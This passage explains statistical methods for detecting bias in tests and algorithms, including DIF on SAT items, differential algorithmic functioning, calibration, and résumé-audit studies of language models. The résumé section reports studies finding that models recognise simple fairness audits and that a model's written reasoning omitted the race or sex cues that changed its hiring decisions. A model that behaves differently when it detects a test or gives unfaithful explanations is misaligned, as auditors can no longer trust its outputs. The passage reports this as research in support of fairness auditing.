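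In *Unfair Treatment?* (2010), Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson repeated the analysis on newer data, using SAT results from 1994 and 1999 for students in California. They again found the pattern for black and white students on verbal questions. According to Inside Higher Ed, they found no such pattern for Latino students or in mathematics. They concluded that admissions decisions based mainly on the SAT appeared to be biased against black applicants. The College Board, which owns the test, answered that the results were inconsistent and that a Californian sample might be too narrow.

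Dorans's 2010 reply undermines the replication's broader conclusion. The four editions that Santelices and Wilson studied contained only two sets of questions, each in two different orders. In their samples, the correlation between a question's DIF and the share of students who got it right was −0.41 for one group of students in 1999 and −0.14 for another, although both groups answered the same questions. The samples had only 700 to 900 black students for each year, spread over nearly 100 possible scores. Dorans used all 227,931 white and 28,753 black students who took the 1999 edition and found a correlation of −0.18 between DIF and black students' success rates. For the 1994 edition, the correlation was −0.02.

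The DIF on individual questions was small too. Of 468 verbal questions on the six SAT forms given in 1999, 452 were in class A, 15 in class B and one in class C, and the class C question favored black students. Small DIF is to be expected here, because ETS had been screening SAT questions for it since the late 1980s.

Dorans works for the company that makes the test, but his figures count against much of Freedle's case. He never denied that the correlation exists, but some of it may have nothing to do with culture. Hard questions measure low scorers less reliably, and he argues that this alone could produce a negative correlation. The pattern Freedle noticed seems real on some editions, but it is weak and varies between editions.

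Even a strong pattern wouldn't have shown that the SAT favors white students. Because DIF balances out among people with equal totals, an advantage for white students on easy questions must come with an advantage for black students on others. The statistics can't show whether the easy questions are unfair to black students or the hard ones are unfair to white students. Freedle's theory about everyday words gives a reason to blame the easy questions, but it needs its own evidence, such as data on which students hear which words at home. For the same reason, Dorans's classes couldn't reveal a disadvantage spread over the whole test. Whether colleges treat black applicants fairly is a separate question, because a test that measures two groups equally well can still predict their grades with different errors.

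### Causal definitions of a fair question

Suk and Lyu's *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2025), a working paper listed by the Youmi Lab, redefines a fair question in terms of causes. It uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under different conditions. A single-world intervention graph is a causal diagram that splits a variable into its actual value and the value an imagined intervention gives it. On a simple causal definition, a question is fair if a person's chance of answering it correctly would be the same had they belonged to the other group, with ability held fixed.

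This can give a different answer from ordinary DIF, even if the investigator knows everyone's true ability. Suppose that coaching is equally common in both groups, and that it raises general ability but also drills one type of question. Group 2 went to worse schools. People in group 2 are then more likely to have had coaching than people in group 1 with the same ability, so they do better on the drilled questions. A DIF analysis shows an advantage for group 2, although belonging to group 2 has no direct effect on anyone's answer. By drawing the causes, the investigator can see this possibility and the need to collect data on coaching.

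The drawing depends on assumptions, most of which the test answers can't confirm. It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race but not their ability, when race has affected their schooling from the beginning. It is much easier to change the question. The company could write a second version of the sailing question without the sailing term and randomly give each applicant one of the two. If group 1's success rate is 60 percent with the term and 61 percent without it, and group 2's is 48 percent with it and 57 percent without it, the wording accounts for about 8 points of the original 12-point gap.

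An experiment like this needs many people. With 300 from each group taking each version, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 8-point estimate runs from about −3 to 19. With 1,200, or 4,800 people in all, it runs from about 2 to 14. Few employers have that many applicants for an experiment, but a large test maker can include both versions in its regular exams as unscored trial questions.

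## Testing an algorithm's inputs and decisions for content bias

An investigator can look for content bias in a model much as in a DIF analysis, by comparing similar people from different groups. Researchers have proposed two such comparisons, which are easy to confuse with each other and with DIF because all three hold one quantity equal and compare another.

| Comparison | Quantity compared across groups | People matched on |
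|---|---|---|
| DIF | P(I = 1 \| θ, A), the chance of a right answer | Ability |
| Feature comparison | P(X \| R, A), the values of one input | The model's score |
| DAF | P(D = 1 \| W, A), the chance of a decision | An attribute that justifies the decision |

### Comparing inputs at equal scores

The feature comparison is the one that Hutchinson and Mitchell suggested in 2019. Suppose a bank's model calculates R = 30 + income − deductions, with income in thousands of dollars, and treats a score of 80 as an 80 percent chance of repaying. Among applicants who score 80, people in group 1 earn $50,000 on average and have no deductions. People in group 2 earn $60,000 and lose 10 points. The $10,000 gap in income fits at least three situations:

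| Reason for the 10-point deduction | Group 1 repays | Group 2 repays | Group at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts, which lower repayment as much as the model assumes | 80% | 80% | Neither |
| A postcode that has nothing to do with repayment | 80% | 90% | Group 2 |
| Debts, which lower repayment twice as much as the model assumes | 80% | 70% | Group 1 |

In the last case, the model is unfair to group 1, which also has the lower income. The bank gives both groups the same score, although people in group 1 are safer borrowers. The bank cannot distinguish the three cases by income alone, so it needs to know who repaid.

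A gap like this is almost unavoidable. When a score is a weighted sum, the weighted differences between groups at the same score must add up to zero, as +10 for income and −10 for deductions do here. If both groups had the same incomes overall but group 2 owed more, group 2 would still have the higher income at each score, because its members would need higher pay to offset their larger debts. An auditor who looked only at income would wrongly conclude that the model required higher pay from group 2.

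DIF has a firmer basis than the feature comparison, because all the questions on an arithmetic test are supposed to measure arithmetic, so equally able people should do about equally well on each. There is no similar reason to expect equally safe borrowers to have equal incomes. The feature comparison is still useful for finding inputs that may be biased. An investigator can multiply each input's weight by the group difference in that input, look for the inputs that lower a group's score the most, and ask the bank to justify them. In this example, the list would single out the deduction.

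### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, moved the comparison from inputs to decisions. They call W the "fair attribute". It consists of one or more variables that people accept as a valid ground for the decision. An algorithm has no differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if, at every value w,

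P(D = 1 | W = w, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | W = w, A = 2)

This rule is the same as independence when there is no W, and the same as separation when the criterion Y replaces W. Suk and Han acknowledge that machine-learning researchers already called the general rule "conditional statistical parity". Suk and Han added a distinction between kinds of disparity and a set of methods for detecting them, both taken from testing.

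Suppose a program shortlists job applicants, and W is each applicant's score on a sample of the work. The table gives the share of applicants it shortlists from group 1, and from group 2 under two kinds of DAF.

| Work-sample score | Group 1 | Group 2, uniform DAF | Group 2, nonuniform DAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| Middle | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| High | 80% | 67% | 67% |

DAF is uniform when the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every value of W. In the uniform column, group 2's odds are always half of group 1's. The gap in percentage points still varies, from 9 to 17, so whether DAF counts as uniform depends on whether the groups are compared by odds or by percentage points. In the nonuniform column, group 2 has an advantage among weak applicants and a disadvantage among strong ones. If each band holds the same number of people, the program shortlists half of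 each group, so comparing overall rates would not reveal the disadvantage to strong applicants from group 2.

Suk and Han adapted three methods from DIF analysis. The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression work as they do for test questions, with W in place of the total score and the decision in place of the answer. The residual method uses a combination of machine-learning models to predict the decision from W alone, then subtracts the prediction from the actual decision. If everyone is predicted to have a 50 percent chance of being shortlisted, but the program shortlists 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the average residuals are +0.05 and −0.05. A difference between the groups in average residuals indicates uniform DAF, and a difference in average squared residuals indicates nonuniform DAF.

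In simulated data with 1,000 people in each group and an odds ratio of about 1.5, all three methods caught uniform DAF at least 95 percent of the time. When the DAF was nonuniform and balanced, as in the last column of the table, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged it in only about 5 percent of trials, which is its false alarm rate. The tests designed for nonuniform DAF caught it in 86 to 88 percent of trials. But when the DAF was purely uniform, the squared-residual test gave false alarms about 9 or 10 percent of the time, twice as often as it should. Logistic regression is the easiest place to start, but it can mislead if the true relationship between W and the decision isn't logistic.

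### The grade-retention study

Suk and Han then built an algorithm to advise teachers on which children should repeat kindergarten. Their data covered 11,532 pupils from a national survey of American children who started kindergarten in 1998. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from 60 variables whether a child had repeated kindergarten. The variables included test scores, teachers' ratings of behavior and facts about the family. They also included gender, race, ethnicity and poverty, so the forest could use these directly.

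The researchers combined six scores from reading, mathematics and general knowledge tests into one measure of ability, W. The algorithm recommended repeating the year for every child whose predicted chance reached a threshold, and the researchers tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05.

Statistical parity, also called independence, failed at every threshold for gender, race, ethnicity and poverty. At thresholds of 0.40 and below, all three methods detected DAF for gender, race and ethnicity, and much of it was nonuniform. For poverty, the residual method detected DAF at the lower thresholds, but logistic regression detected none at any threshold. Suk and Han concluded that a threshold above 0.40 can make the algorithm "DAF-free".

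That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Few children repeat kindergarten. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024), a later analysis of black and white pupils from the same survey, reports an average predicted chance of repeating of only 0.039. Raising the threshold leaves fewer children on the list, so any test loses power.

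Suppose there are 5,000 boys and 5,000 girls with similar test scores. The algorithm picks 240 boys and 160 girls at the low threshold, and 48 boys and 32 girls at the high one. The odds ratio is about 1.5 at both thresholds, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 1.9 at the low threshold and from 0.96 to 2.4 at the high one. The same disparity would therefore be statistically significant only at the low threshold.

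The study's simulations can't show which explanation is right, because they kept the groups at 1,000 and did not examine how rare the decision was. The plotted curves help a little. At a threshold of 0.45, the groups' curves mostly agree, but they separate somewhat for race and poverty among children with very low test scores. A disparity matters most among these children because they are the most likely to repeat the year.

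An investigator in this position should report, at every threshold, the number of people picked from each group and the odds ratio with its confidence interval. It also helps to compare the predicted chances across groups at equal W, because every pupil has a prediction and raising the threshold doesn't change it. If the forest overstates the risk for one group, it still does so at a threshold of 0.45, and the fault will reappear in the decisions when a school lowers the threshold.

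### Choosing the attribute that justifies a decision

The result of a DAF analysis depends heavily on the choice of W. Suk and Han used test scores because they thought that holding a child back should depend on general ability. But schools also hold children back for immaturity, and the forest's inputs included teachers' ratings of self-control and attention to learning. If boys get lower ratings for self-control than girls with the same test scores, some of the DAF for gender could come from that difference. Someone who thinks maturity is a good reason to repeat kindergarten would put the ratings into W, which might remove part of the DAF, while someone who suspects that teachers judge boys too harshly would leave them out.

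This choice can make the test meaningless. If W contains every input to the algorithm and group is not one of them, people with the same W always get the same decision, so the algorithm can never show DAF. A company that wants to pass therefore has an incentive to call as many inputs as possible "justified".

When knowledge of the subject is limited, Suk and Han suggest that researchers might choose W by how well variables predict the outcome. This is risky because postcode may predict loan repayment well, and past decisions by prejudiced teachers may predict future ones very well. Their advice to involve the people who design, use and live with the algorithm is better. An investigator can also choose two or three defensible versions of W before seeing any results, run the analysis with each, and publish all the results.

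A biased W causes a harder problem, which Suk and Han leave to later research. Suppose a reading test understates the ability of children in group 2 by 5 points, and a school holds back everyone who scores below 40. Children with equal scores get equal treatment, so there is no DAF. But a child from group 2 who should score 43 scores 38 and repeats the year, while an equally good reader from group 1 moves up. If the school corrected for the bias, it would treat children with the same recorded score differently, and a DAF analysis would flag the correction as a fault. So checks on what W measures and how testers collect it have to come before the DAF analysis. Even then, Suk and Han say, an algorithm with DAF is only potentially unfair.

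### Disadvantages at the intersection of two groups

Suk and Han (2024) extend the method to people who belong to two groups at once, such as black girls. They define "interactive DAF" as occurring when, among people with equal W, the disparity on one attribute depends on another attribute.

Their best example is an algorithm that recommends Colombian students for cash transfers, payments that depend on conditions such as attending school. It recommended 59.4 percent of girls who were older than usual for their grade, compared with 73.9 percent of other girls, 75.3 percent of older boys and 74.7 percent of other boys. The older girls were thus about 15 points behind every other group. Comparing students only by sex, or only by age for their grade, hides most of this gap. The rates are about 71 percent for all girls and 75 percent for all boys, and about 68 percent for all older students and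 74 percent for the others.

Poverty did not explain the gap. When W was the government's poverty index, the poorest older girls had about the same chance as the other poorest students. As poverty decreased, older girls' chance fell steeply, while the other groups' chances stayed fairly stable. Suk and Han conclude that the algorithm discriminates. But its designers built it to find the students who would benefit most from a transfer, and older girls in better-off families may benefit less. That would be a defense of the algorithm if the program exists to get results, but a poor one if the program exists to relieve need.

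Tests for interactions need a lot of people. In simulations with 500 people in each of four groups, logistic regression detected interactive DAF 80 percent of the time, and a method that shrinks small effects to zero detected it less than half the time. With 1,000 people in each group, the rates rose to 98 percent and roughly 80 percent. The kindergarten data included only 663 black girls, few of whom repeated the year. In those data, the researchers found DAF among the four groups of black and white boys and girls at every threshold from 0.20 to 0.30, but the methods gave different results on whether it was interactive.

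### Machine-learning measurement bias

DAF concerns decisions. Many models instead measure something about a person, such as personality or writing skill, and leave the decision to someone else. Louis Tay and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)*, say that such a model has measurement bias when it functions differently across groups. They compare its scores with the "ground truth", the measurement that developers trained it to reproduce, and describe four ways to do so:

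1. Take people from each group with the same ground-truth score, at several levels, and compare the model's scores.
2. Compare the whole distributions, to see whether the model widens or narrows the gap that exists in the ground truth.
3. Compare the model's accuracy in each group.
4. Fit a regression of the model's scores on the ground truth, and test whether the groups need different lines.

Comparing only the averages can miss bias when the groups' lines cross, as with nonuniform DIF. Comparing accuracy can also mislead, because correlations are usually lower in a group whose members are more alike, even if the model works equally well for them.

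Tay and colleagues distinguish measurement bias from differences in group averages. Women generally describe themselves as more agreeable than men do, and a model that reproduces this difference is not biased by their definition. An employer would still have to justify hiring for agreeableness.

Matching people on the ground truth can mislead when the groups really do differ. Suppose group 1 averages 55 and group 2 averages 45 on a personality scale. Within each group, people who get a particular prediction have ground-truth scores that average to that prediction, and predictions correlate at 0.4 with ground-truth scores. Among people whose ground-truth score is 50, the average prediction is then 55 − (0.16 × 5) = 54.2 in group 1 and 45 + (0.16 × 5) = 45.8 in group 2, where 0.16 is the square of 0.4. The model looks badly biased, although it neither overpredicts nor underpredicts for either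 group. This is the conflict between separation and sufficiency again. Tay and colleagues avoid it by working mainly with groups whose ground-truth scores have the same distribution, but an investigator with real applicants often won't have such groups.

### Software that scores essays

These checks suit essay-scoring software because developers usually train it to reproduce human raters' marks. Suppose that, on a six-point scale, the software's marks match the raters' on average for native speakers but are 0.3 points lower than the raters' for second-language writers. The software may be using something that the raters ignored, such as sentence length or unusual spelling. An investigator can look for it by comparing the features of essays that got the same human mark but different software marks.

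As with interview scores, the comparison will show no gap if the raters also marked down second-language writers for minor language errors. To avoid this, an editor can correct the grammar in a copy of each essay without changing the argument, and new raters can confirm that the content is the same. If the software then scores the corrected copies 0.1 points higher for native speakers and 0.6 points higher for second-language writers, language errors account for 0.5 points of the difference between the groups. That is probably a fault on a history exam, but language errors may be what the software should measure on an exam in written English.

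### Swapping one input at a time

Changing the grammar while keeping the argument the same is an experiment, so it shows how one input affects the output. A flag for DIF or DAF shows only an association with group membership. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) makes this point about DIF.

Experiments of this kind are cheap with language models, the programs behind chatbots, which many employers now use to read résumés. The usual design copies a method that economists developed for human employers, and has five steps:

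1. Collect realistic résumés, and use the same model, prompt and settings as the employer.
2. Make copies of each résumé that differ only in the name, using many names for each group.
3. Have the model judge each copy separately. If the employer asks it to rank applicants, vary their order.
4. Count the pairs in which the decision changes. If b pairs favor group 1, c favor group 2 and there are n pairs in all, the gap is (b − c)/n.
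5. Add a copy with an irrelevant change, such as a different hobby, to see how much the output changes anyway.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also used résumés without names as a control. This can show whether having any name at all changes a model's ratings, which a comparison of men with women would not reveal. One version of Gemini, Google's model, rated the same weak résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

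A name is a crude signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for such audits, notes that some names signal race more strongly than others and that many also suggest a social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. Dialect should therefore be tested separately. Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models respond more kindly to an explicit mention of a group than to the same information conveyed indirectly.

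A name swap also can't reveal a disadvantage that comes from the rest of the résumé. If a model lowers scores for employment gaps, it treats Emily and Greg alike when their résumés are identical, but it still ranks fewer women highly if women have more gaps. The investigator should run a separate experiment that removes the gap and keeps the name, or test for DAF on real applicants.

### What recent résumé audits found

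In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in a pair differed only in whether the name sounded black or white, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the black-sounding name in 443. The gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 2.4. A large field experiment with human recruiters at big American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

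None of the 13 later models significantly favored white-sounding names. Nine favored black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and seven of these results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap by race or gender.

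Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well went too far at first and later stabilized. That would explain the pattern, but they had only one model from 2023 and didn't test the cause. The size of the study is worth copying, because an employer that tested only 500 pairs, and whose decisions changed as often as GPT-3.5's, would get an interval of about 2 points either way and could easily miss a gap this size.

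Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question matters by sending five recent models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients. The models rated applicants singly, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups or sexes was significant after correction. Black-sounding names did get ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was about as large as any demographic effect, or larger.

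This null result is more informative than the one above a threshold of 0.40 in the kindergarten study because the researchers checked which disparities they could have missed. They planted disparities of known size in the data and recovered the larger ones, but not reliably the smallest. They also decided in advance that a penalty of 0.067 places in a ranking was worth ruling out, and collected enough extra data to rule it out for jobs. They could not rule it out for loans or emergency patients.

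The researchers nearly made a serious mistake in one part of the study, where a change in the prompt's wording seemed to bias the models against black applicants by 0.32 points. The black and white names in that part were on different résumés. When the researchers compared the same résumés, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

Other audits have found different patterns. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large 2025 experiment in which models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to black men's. A check of race alone could obscure this pattern. The paper also describes mixed results from India. One study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines an earlier step, when a model summarizes a résumé for whoever judges it next.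 Names subtly changed the wording of the summaries, which made later decisions less stable. An audit of average scores can miss this effect because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Why simple and realistic prompts give different results

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with short prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought them back. The gaps always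 favored black and female applicants.

The bias stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from the description of the company, Meta. Those phrases had seemed the obvious cause. Nobody has a full explanation, but a few things probably contribute.

A lenient prompt, which leads a model to accept nearly everyone, can hide a bias that would appear if more applicants were close to the cutoff. Suppose a name raises a model's rating of an applicant by a tenth of a standard deviation. This would raise an acceptance rate of 50 percent to 54 percent, but a rate of 98 percent only to 98.4 percent. A very strict prompt can also hide the bias, and Karvonen and Marks had to replace one model in the selective test because it rejected almost everybody.

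Models may also recognize a simple audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same résumé under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the résumés varied in quality. The models ranked the four identical résumés equally every time, but this doesn't show that they were hiding a preference, because they also ranked résumés equally every time when only a hobby or neighborhood differed. Investigators therefore can't measure a preference by having models rank otherwise identical applicants.

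The two studies are compatible because Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models and deliberately short prompts. Their null result doesn't show how those models would behave if the prompt included a company description and a strict quota. An employer has to test its own prompt, and test again whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model.

Removing names from résumés does not reliably prevent racial bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. College ties can signal things other than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representations of race, which they had located using other data.

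Reading a model's explanations doesn't work either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Suppressing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked much better than instructions. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, and most of the models lost little general ability. But an employer that rents a model over the internet can't do this, because it doesn't have access to the model's internals.

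## Checking whether equal scores predict equal performance

Even if nobody can find fault with a test's questions, its scores may mislead an employer about how one group will perform. To look for this prediction bias, an investigator compares people from different groups who got the same score and asks who did better afterwards. By the definition in Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966), consistent errors of prediction in either direction count as bias, although Cleary thought the word "unfair" fitted best when the predictions were too low. In the notation used so far, a test has no prediction bias if, at every score r,

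E[Y | R = r, A = 1] = E[Y | R = r, A = 2]

### Fitting the lines

The usual method is linear regression. It looks like the logistic regression for DIF, with the later result in place of the answer to a question:

Y = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where G is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2.

1. Fit the equation to everyone with only β₀ and β₁. This gives the common line, which is what an employer would predict without knowing anyone's group.
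2. Subtract each person's predicted result from the actual one, and average these errors by group and by score band. A negative average means that the common line overpredicts the group's performance, and a positive one means that it underpredicts.
3. Add β₂ and β₃, and test β₃ first. If it differs from zero, the groups' lines have different slopes, so the gap depends on the score. Compare the lines at the scores where decisions are close, such as the pass mark.
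4. If the slopes are about equal, drop β₃ and read β₂, the difference in intercepts. This is how much better or worse group 2 performs than group 1 at any given score.
5. Report the gap in standard deviations of the criterion, with a confidence interval. Compare the spread of the errors too, because predictions can be right on average for both groups but much less precise for one.

Suppose the company hires equal numbers from both groups without looking at their test scores, and rates everyone's work a year later. Group 1 averages 55 on the test and group 2 averages 45, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The best-fitting line is Y = 28 + 0.4R for group 1 and Y = 25 + 0.4R for group 2, so β₂ is −3 and β₃ is 0. The common line is Y = 23.5 + 0.46R.

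| Test score | Group 1's average rating | Group 2's average rating | Common prediction | Error for group 1 | Error for group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | 41 | 41.9 | +2.1 | −0.9 |
| 50 | 48 | 45 | 46.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 60 | 52 | 49 | 51.1 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

The common line overpredicts group 2's performance at all three scores, and by more at the higher ones. It is steeper than either group's own line because part of the difference between the groups shows up as an effect of the score. If group 2's line were above group 1's instead, the common line would underpredict group 2's performance, and the company would reject people from group 2 who would have done better than some people it hired from group 1.

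As with nonuniform DIF, when the groups' lines cross, differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If group 2's line were Y = 38 + 0.2R, group 2 would be 4 points ahead of group 1 at a score of 30 and 4 points behind at 70.

### Calibration by group

Machine-learning researchers do much the same check, which they call calibration. A model is calibrated if, among people it gives an 80 percent chance of repaying a loan, 80 percent do repay, and likewise for every other prediction. It is calibrated by group if this holds within each group. Cleary's rule is slightly weaker. If only 70 percent of those people repay, but the share is the same in both groups, the model passes Cleary's check even though it isn't calibrated.

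When the criterion is yes or no, Cleary's rule is the same as sufficiency for the score. When it is a quantity such as a grade average, sufficiency is stricter because it also requires the same spread of results in both groups at each score. Model auditors usually sort people into bands of similar scores instead of fitting straight lines. Bands can reveal a curve that a straight line would miss, but each band needs enough people from each group.

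### What studies of the SAT found

Cleary compared the regression lines that predicted black and white students' grades from SAT scores at three colleges. She found no significant difference between the lines at the two colleges in the eastern United States. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, but the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. She used both a random sample of white students and a sample matched to the black students on curriculum and class, in case the groups' grades differed because they took different courses. Many integrated colleges had too few black students to study, and she drew no general conclusion from the three.

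Later, larger studies also mostly found overprediction, and not only for first-year grades. Jencks and Phillips conclude from this that the SAT has no prediction bias, by which they mean no bias against black applicants. By Cleary's definition, overprediction is also a bias, but in favor of the group whose performance is overpredicted.

The pattern also appears by sex and parental education. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 223,000 students at 171 institutions. Predictions from SAT scores and high school grades were too high for underrepresented minority students, men and students whose parents had less education, and slightly too low for women. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that high school grades alone often overpredict black and Hispanic students' college grades by more than grades and test scores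 together do. A college that dropped the test and relied on high school grades would therefore probably overpredict these students' performance by more.

*Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses records of students who entered several of the most selective American colleges between 2017 and 2023. It reports "no calibration bias" because SAT and ACT scores did not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds. Students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups earned slightly lower grades than others with the same scores, and the difference was statistically significant. Students from less advantaged high schools also earned slightly lower grades, but that difference was not statistically significant.

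The lines may differ partly because of differences between high schools. Mbekeani and Koretz studied graduates of New York City's public high schools who went on to the City University of New York, and found no differential prediction by race among students from the same high school. Differences between schools could therefore look like racial differences if black and Hispanic students more often attend schools whose graduates, whatever their race, do worse in college than their scores suggest. A college that ignores which school an applicant attended would still overpredict these students' performance, but it could look for a cause in the differences between schools.

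If women more often take leniently graded courses, they will get better grades than men with the same scores, even if the test measures both equally well. An investigator can check for this by comparing men and women within the same courses.

### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The largest set of results for jobs comes from the General Aptitude Test Battery. The United States Employment Service used the battery to refer people to employers and adjusted the scores by race. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* reanalyzed 72 studies of the battery, covering 6,290 black and 11,923 nonminority employees. The measure of job performance was usually a supervisor's rating.

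The slopes differed significantly in only 2 of the 72 studies. Of the other 70, the intercepts differed significantly in 26, and in 25 of those the black employees' line was lower. The median gap in intercepts was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The typical overprediction for black employees from a common line was smaller and, as in the example above, grew with the score, from 0.05 standard deviations for those with low scores to 0.13 for those with average scores and 0.18 for those with high scores.

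So the battery did not generally underpredict black employees' ratings, but it also predicted very little. The average correlation between scores and ratings was 0.19 for nonminority employees and 0.12 for black employees, so scores accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in one group's ratings and 1 percent in the other's. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for black employees was 0.03 or less. Cleary's check can't detect this weakness, because if two groups perform equally well, a test with random scores produces the same flat prediction line for both and passes.

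### When the criterion is biased too

The check assumes the criterion is correct. Suppose the hiring test understates the skill of people in group 2 by 7.5 points. At a slope of 0.4, they should perform 3 points better than people in group 1 with the same score. If supervisors also rate them 3 points too low, the two lines coincide and the test appears to have no fault. A dislike of a certain accent, for example, could lower both an interview score and a later rating. Hutchinson and Mitchell similarly raise the possibility that the SAT is biased, but less so than college grades.

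A 1985 review by Kraiger and Ford, described by the National Academies, provides some evidence on how far supervisors' ratings can be trusted. It combined 74 studies and found that white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64 percent of black workers, while black supervisors rated the average black worker above 67 percent of white workers. At least one group of supervisors must have been wrong, unless the two groups supervised different people or saw different work.

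A second review, by Ford and colleagues in 1986, compared ratings with more objective measures, such as units produced, accidents and absences. The average correlation between race and performance was 0.20 for ratings and 0.21 for the objective measures, so prejudice among raters can't easily explain the whole difference. The two correlations differ more for particular kinds of performance. For work done directly on the job, the correlation was 0.22 for ratings and 0.16 for objective measures. For job-related thinking, it was 0.23 for ratings and 0.34 for objective measures. Objective measures can also have faults, since a worker who gets the oldest machine will produce fewer units.

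An investigator should therefore run the check with at least two criteria that are unlikely to share a fault, such as a supervisor's rating and a work sample that strangers grade with the names removed. If the gap between the lines differs a lot from one criterion to another, the investigator should examine the criteria before the test.

### People whose performance nobody saw

Selective labels can create a difference between the lines or conceal one. Suppose the company also interviews applicants and requires higher interview scores from group 2. Among the people it hires with a test score of 50, those from group 1 average 65 points in the interview and those from group 2 average 75. If each additional interview point is associated with 0.2 more points of performance, group 2 employees will perform 2 points better on average than group 1 employees with the same test score. The test will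 seem to underpredict group 2's performance, even if the lines would coincide among all applicants.

Preferences in a group's favor have the opposite effect. If a college accepts weaker essays or references from some groups, members of those groups may earn lower grades than others with equal scores. This could explain part of the overprediction in studies of selective American colleges, many of which gave racial preferences at the time. Friedman and colleagues note that their check for bias is safe if the unrecorded reasons for admission are related to scores in the same way in each group, but racial preferences are one reason to doubt that they are.

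The best protection is to hire for a while without using the score, as the company in the example does. If it can't do that for every applicant, it can hire a few at random from those below the pass mark. Otherwise it should record everything that influenced each decision and include it in the regression, and the report should say that the result applies only to people like those the company hired.

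### Narrow ranges and small samples

Investigators sometimes compare groups' correlations instead of their regression lines, which is risky because selection lowers a correlation even when it doesn't change the line. If a test correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and the company hires on the score so that employees' scores have half the standard deviation of applicants' scores, the correlation among employees falls to about 0.28, even though people with a given score perform just as well as before.

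In a case Cleary describes from Georgia's state colleges, scores and grades at first correlated less closely for black women than for other women, with no difference between black men and other men. After a correction for the narrower range of scores at the black colleges, the correlations were higher for black students. Unequal correlations may mean that a test is less useful for choosing among members of one group, which can matter to an employer, but they don't show whether its predictions are too high or too low.

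Investigators can miss differences between the two groups' lines when samples are small. The battery studies had on average 87 black employees and 166 others. A study of that size will detect an intercept gap of a quarter of a standard deviation less than half the time, so 26 significant results out of 70 are compatible with a gap in most of the jobs. Differences in slope are even harder to detect. Only two were significant, fewer than chance alone should produce. But the slope was steeper for nonminority employees in 47 of the 72 studies, and the average difference across all 72 was too large to be chance. An employer with one small study should combine its results with those from other studies of the same test for similar jobs.

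### Unbiased measurement and unbiased prediction

When groups differ in average ability, a test usually can't pass both a DIF analysis and a comparison of regression lines. The psychologist Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that, outside some unusual cases, if a test measures ability in the same way in both groups, equal scores will not predict equal performance.

Suppose the groups' average abilities are one standard deviation apart, and the test measures ability without bias. Its reliability, the share of the variation in scores within each group that reflects real differences in ability, is 0.8. The best estimate of a person's ability is then

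expected ability = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

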